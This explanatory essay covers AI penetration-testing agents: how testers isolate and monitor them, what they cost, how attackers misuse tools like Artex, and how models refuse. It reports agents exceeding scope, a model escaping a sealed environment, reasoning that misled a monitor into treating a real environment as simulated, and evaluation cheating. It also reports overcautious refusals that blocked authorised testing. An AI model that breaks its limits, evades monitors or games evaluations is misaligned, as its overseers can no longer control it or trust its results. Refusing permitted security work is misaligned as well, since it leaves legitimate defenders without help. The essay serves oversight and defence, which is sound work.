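Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices Anthropic now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The main one is to isolate the test environment, which by default should have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. Anthropic also asks testers to verify this isolation before every evaluation.

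An isolated agent lacks online help, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy, and it can't attack suppliers or deceive strangers. The test therefore leaves out two of the most common ways into a company. AISI hopes that finer controls, which permit some connections and block others, will preserve more realism. Full isolation isn't possible on a client's live network, so the client would have to accept a test on a copy or rely more heavily on the other safeguards.

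Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, and setup errors are common enough that even Zero Energy had one. Anthropic therefore wants testers to look for weak points beforehand by having the model try to escape under close human supervision and without internet access.

The AI tester's instructions should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic advises wording limits as orders rather than descriptions, because a model wrongly told that it has no internet access may mistake the real internet for part of the exercise. Stating the limits takes little realism away from the test, since human testers know their scope too. But it is weak protection by itself. In the 40-person trial, most testers with AI went out of scope even though the agent had been told the limits.

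Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable in principle, because agents tend to look for other routes when they can't complete the task they were given. This safeguard conflicts with realism. Zero Energy was realistic partly because nobody knew in advance whether it could be solved, and the owner of a well-defended company can't promise a tester that there is a way in. An agent is therefore most likely to go outside its limits on the best-defended networks.

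Live supervision is meant to catch an agent that breaks its limits. Anthropic recommends a monitor that is given the scope, follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the agent breaks the limits. No single person could watch a 34-hour run, so software has to do much of this work. Software monitors can also be misled. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor missed it because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

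False alarms would make the agent look worse at long attacks than it is. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, and each flag ends the run. An attack of 100 actions would finish without a false alarm about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), but an attack of 1,000 actions only about 37% of the time. Having a person review each alarm before ending the run would reduce this problem, but it would give a straying agent more time to act outside its limits. A person who approves every action also slows the attack and may end up steering it.

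Testers should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. Anthropic's own system blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers then have to decide how to score the interrupted run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, fails in six and is stopped in four. Its success rate is 50% if the stopped runs count as failures, but it could have been as high as 70% if the agent had kept to the rules and succeeded in all four. Reporting the stopped runs separately shows this uncertainty. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, as AISI found when it had to clean up on GitHub.

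Reviewing the logs before accepting a score reduces realism the least, because the attack is already over. AISI manually reviews the logs behind all its published capability results and, as far as it knows, no model has achieved one of them by cheating undetected. But it warns that evaluators under time pressure may not be able to review logs thoroughly. At worst, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI says it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

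Even a search of a large number of logs can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

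## Do the same tools make real attacks cheaper?

Isolating an AI tester, watching it work and reading its logs all cost money. A criminal can skip all three, so a testing tool may be cheaper to misuse than to use properly. Model fees are already low, at about $1 to $950 for a long attack run in the published cases. Since September 2026, Britain's NCSC has seen a rise in attacks with such tools on organisations that never agreed to a test.

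### The price of a finding

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin and colleagues report that one 16-hour ARTEMIS run at Stanford, using GPT-5, cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour. The other, using a mix of models for the same length of time, cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. The paper compares these rates with $60 an hour for a professional, which matches the average American penetration tester's salary of $125,034 spread over a working year.

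The table gives the cost of the first ten hours of each run, because only those hours counted towards the ranking. For the professionals, it gives two costs, one based on the $2,000 flat fee each received and one based on a rate of $60 an hour.

| Tester | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
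| Ten professionals, flat fee | 69 | $20,000 | $290 |
| Ten professionals, $60 an hour | 69 | $6,000 | $87 |

The GPT-5 run was much cheaper than the professionals at either price. The mixed-model run, which ranked higher, cost less than a quarter as much per finding as the professionals at their flat fee, but about three-quarters as much at $60 an hour. Neither price for the professionals is clearly right. The $60 rate is based on a salary, which leaves out insurance, office costs and the testing firm's profit, so a client would pay more. The researchers set the flat fee themselves.

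The agents' cost figures exclude most of the human work. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout, and someone in IT watched the network. Paying one supervisor $60 an hour would raise the cost to about $130 per valid finding for both ARTEMIS runs, more than the professionals cost at the same rate. However, the Stanford supervisors were students, who would presumably cost less, and one person might be able to watch several agents.

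Someone also had to weed out the invalid reports, which made up five of the 11 from the GPT-5 run. The fees don't include the cost of developing ARTEMIS either, although anyone who downloads the free code avoids that cost.

Newer models do more for the same money. AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest simulated network, cost a median of $168. Thesis9 estimates that the fastest run cost $50. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so the model cost very roughly $11 an hour. Every run succeeded, so no money went to failed attempts. The $168 can't be compared with the cost of a human team because there is no human result on the same network.

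Open-weight models can be cheaper still. In its July 2026 study of these models, AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

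However, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older Claude model. A cheap attempt is not the same as a cheap break-in:

cost per break-in = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds once in 200 attempts costs $200 per break-in, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a much harder network.

### Why cheap attempts help attackers more

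An attacker who wants money has reason to try a target whenever the chance of success multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose a break-in would earn $10,000. If an attempt takes a person ten hours at $60 an hour, it is worth making only when the chance of success is above 6%. Ten hours of the cheaper ARTEMIS run cost $182, which lowers that threshold to about 2%, and a $10 attempt would lower it to 0.1%. Falling prices therefore make smaller and better-defended organisations worth attacking, even if the tool is no better than a person at breaking in.

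The $10,000 figure is invented, and a testing tool doesn't reduce an attacker's work in negotiating a ransom and laundering the money, or the risk of prison. People also still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

But most of the costs missing from the Stanford figures apply only to defenders. A criminal doesn't need a supervisor to keep an agent within scope. If the agent reports a false finding, the criminal wastes one attempt, whereas a tester's client has to pay someone to investigate it. The criminal also needs only one way in, not the full list a client wants.

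### Testing tools in attackers' hands

Attackers used general-purpose AI before the current testing tools spread. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

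For much of 2026, officials feared more attacks than they saw. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still true on 3 November.

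By then, attackers had been using Artex for at least two months. Artex is a free penetration-testing tool that a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. It is a scaffold that works with almost any language model, and is not the same tool as Stanford's ARTEMIS. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November warning that both criminals and states were using Artex. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. These are presumably the fastest cases, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical intrusion takes.

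The alert, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, gives two examples of the harm. Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack on customers of the ConnectWise backup service led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts.

The European Commission was also a target. It detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after press reports. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission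 called the attack "AI-generated" but didn't name the tool. Politico reported that the EU's security team had identified it as Artex.

On 24 November, the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B and Ellen, 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency described the tools as "originally designed for red teaming", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The post lists Artex and five others. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others left the attacker with a foothold in the network.

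Other governments soon reported the same thing. According to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, and Italy reported that agents had compromised large numbers of systems within hours. In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

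### How large is the rise?

The NCSC's "marked rise" since September could be consistent with reports in September and early November that attacks had not risen in step with patches, though the two seem to conflict. AI-assisted attacks may have risen sharply from almost none without adding much to the total, especially if some attackers switched tools. Attacks also take time to become public. The Commission took four weeks to confirm the attack on it, so an assessment published on 3 November could easily have missed attacks in October.

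Part of the rise may also have come from victims recognizing attacks they would have called ordinary before agencies published the signs of Artex. There is strong evidence that attackers are using the tools, but only weak evidence about how many extra attacks the tools have caused, because none of these statements gives the number of attacks before and after September.

Counts of installed copies don't settle whether Artex makes real attacks cheaper. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup cites a later count of 8,427 in data collected between June and 24 November. The second figure may include panels that had already gone offline, so the two counts don't show a fivefold increase. Some panels belong to researchers and authorised red teams.

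People can also blame AI too readily. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, American banks and air traffic within days of the FBI alert, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking any of them to the tool.

### Faster attacks, familiar methods

The agencies agree that the tools have made attacks faster and more numerous, but not more inventive. CISA finds that attackers still use the same techniques against the same weaknesses, but reach more organisations and try more routes into each. The NCSC found that the attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. This fits the trials on practice machines, where adaptive tools succeeded mainly by persistently trying different known methods. Zero Energy fits this pattern less well because the Astra models did original research there, but few criminals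 can use those models with their safeguards off.

How much skill an attacker still needs is less clear. The FBI believes Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. But Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that although the tools are free, criminals are still working out how to run them, and some are asking for tutors or offering to work for nothing to learn. Gray is watching for services that would run the tools for paying customers, as ransomware gangs already do with their own software. Such a service would remove much of the remaining need for skill.

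The NCSC also considers the attacks easy to detect for now, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. The FBI says the attacks set off sensors but move too quickly for defenders to keep up. An alert about a three-hour attack is of little use if an analyst first reads it the next morning.

This changes what counts as a realistic test. In the comparison with AttackMate, Caldera sent some commands faster than any person could type. That speed was unrealistic for imitating a human attacker, but it is less unrealistic now that some real attackers are programs. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, a notice of 5 December 2026, the FBI warns that traditional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure resilience against "human-paced attacks", and it recommends automated testing as well.

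### Should researchers publish attack tools?

Security tools have long served attackers as well as defenders. Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS's code anyway, arguing that human testing is expensive and can't run continuously, and that the autonomous alternatives are closed products many organisations can't get. They consider the added risk minimal because other groups have released similar tools and such tools are easy to build. They also want to give regulators evidence and let other researchers repeat the work. Some earlier research groups chose to keep their code private.

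The argument about access looks stronger than it did in 2025. If attackers can test a small company's defences every day, a yearly human test is far too infrequent, and a free tool may be the only way the company can afford to test more often. Defenders can also study open tools. The FBI has published signs that help organisations recognise Artex, and such signs are easier to identify for a program anyone can download than for one that criminals keep private.

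The argument about risk is harder to judge. Neither CISA's list of misused tools nor the NCSC's includes ARTEMIS, so there is no public sign that its release contributed to the autumn's attacks. Artex's history also supports the claim that withholding one tool changes little. Its developer removed the code in October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. Of the 8,427 control panels in the later count, 7,596 first appeared after the removal.

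But once a few tools are public, almost any developer can make this argument by truthfully pointing to the others. Releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Attackers now have more tools to choose from, and the British and American lists together name eight frameworks.

ARTEMIS's results also suggest that scaffolds aren't harmless. GPT-5 ranked last at Stanford with one scaffold and seventh with ARTEMIS. Each ran only once, so luck may explain some of the gap, but if a good scaffold helps a defender that much, it should help an attacker too. Lin and colleagues themselves call the speed and efficiency of agents that can run in large numbers the "most critical marginal risk" of autonomous AI, and CISA has since reported both speed and scale.

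Developers can't take code back once they have released it, which is a good reason to give a tool that would clearly help unskilled attackers to known defenders first and publish it later. The delay would hurt small organisations the most, since they are the least likely to be included in the early release.

### Does AI favour attackers?

The case for open release assumes that defenders gain at least as much from these tools as attackers do. Chismon disputed this in September, in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). According to Martin's report, Chismon's argument starts from how each side knows whether it has succeeded. An attacker gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or fails, and automated tools handle such signals well. A defender often gets no signal, because if no attack follows a firewall change, the change may have worked or nobody may have tried.

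Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, so defenders can't let AI act as freely as attackers do.

Chismon's argument applies more to fixing weaknesses than to finding them. Penetration testing is defensive, but testers get the same clear signal as attackers, since they either reach the payroll records or don't. Defenders can also run an agent against a staging copy without endangering the live system. So they can probably use AI to find weaknesses almost as freely as attackers can.

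The NCSC's annual review, which Martin summarised in November, is more hopeful about the long run. It expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The review adds that defenders will need investment and discipline to benefit. The short run may look worse, partly because an attacker with a $50 agent needs neither.

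### Finding faster than fixing

AI has already helped defenders a lot in finding weaknesses. Martin reports that Project DROMOS, a British government pilot planned to last four weeks, grew into work on live government systems and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. The government has since set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. Software makers are also fixing more weaknesses. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a single month.

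A patch protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC's review found that even state-linked attackers often got in through weaknesses that already had a patch. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including running old systems after their makers had stopped supporting them. AI can't easily fix that, because replacing such a system costs money and may interrupt the business.

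Delays in patching become more dangerous when attackers probe more often. Suppose attackers probe a company for a particular weakness once every 60 days on average, at random times, and the company takes 30 days to install the patch. The chance that an attacker finds the weakness before the patch is installed is about 39% (1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>). If cheap tools raise the rate to one probe every six days, the chance rises to more than 99% (1 − e<sup>−5</sup>). To get back to 39%, the company would have to install the patch within three days.

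These numbers are invented, but in this simple model, patching time always has to fall by the same factor as the rate of probing rises. Finding more weaknesses does not help a company that already can't keep up with those it knows about. Some organisations will have to accept disruption instead. Otto reports that the Canadian government warned it might take some public websites and services offline while it applied patches.

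### Refusals, and whom they stop

Developers of closed models try to stop attackers from using them by training the models to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One attacker can make many requests, so these figures don't measure the share of attackers who would be stopped. OpenAI also monitors behaviour across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

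Oathout and colleagues at the AI company Scale compared refusals across six models in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 requests for help with attacks, covering eight kinds of attack skill and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. Another language model classified each answer as a violation if it was aimed at attacking and specific enough to act on.

The worst performer, an unnamed open-weight model, produced violations for 44% of the requests, or about 810. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Scale tests models for AI developers, so it benefits if they worry about such results, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

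The test measures only how readily a model answers. Each request was a single message, whereas attack tools run a model through hundreds of steps. The judge did not run any of the output, so some answers counted as violations might not have worked in practice. A model that refused every question about security would have scored 0%, the best possible result, but been useless to defenders. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and test for it separately by asking about the same topic at different levels of risk.

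Unnecessary refusals matter because most people who ask about security are developers, students and defenders. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests come from attackers, and a filter stops 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It will stop 90 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, a ratio of about 1 to 22. These rates are also invented, but whenever attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly stop legitimate requests.

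Safeguards against misuse have already blocked some legitimate testing. Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero at Stanford because they refused an authorised job. OpenAI admits that Astra's checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and that long-running agents may trigger them. This could affect AI penetration tests, which are usually both defensive and long.

OpenAI's answer is vetted access. It planned to give Astra's most advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can then refuse fewer requests from people it has checked, which makes more sense than guessing a stranger's intentions from one request. But OpenAI also decides who counts as a defender, and an independent tester or a small foreign charity may find it harder to qualify than a large bank.

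Vetting works only while the approved person controls the account. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using Artex to steal login details for AI services and then using those accounts to run further thefts. An attacker with a stolen account pays nothing to use even the most expensive model. The NCSC has also noted that attackers buy access from illegal resellers.

### Cheap models without safeguards

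Attackers can also avoid the safeguards on closed models by choosing other models. The FBI examined Artex installations that attackers controlled and found Chinese models most often, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their apparent lack of guardrails. Yu and colleagues chose a model from the same family for their 40-person trial, partly because it seldom interrupts its users, and it would seldom interrupt criminals either.

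Their trial is therefore also a rough guide to what attackers gain. Testers with the model scored on average more than twice as much as those without it, and many more of them reached the internal network. The trial had no defenders responding to alerts, so real attackers would probably gain less against a company that has them.

Attackers mostly use weaker models, which suggests that refusals and monitoring do some good, but only until the freely available models catch up. In July, AISI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If GPT-6 Astra's abilities followed the same pattern, an open-weight model could match them in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions against assuming this, because its July result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

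Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban accounts or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the model's refusal training. But AISI also lists benefits, including that an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it and rely on it not to change. A penetration tester can therefore use one without sending a client's passwords or details of unrepaired weaknesses to an outside company.

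Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model's weights are released, since users can't easily prompt a model to use knowledge it never acquired. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This loss of ability affects defenders as much as attackers. It was also small compared with the general progress in AI, since the previous Kimi model had scored 33%.
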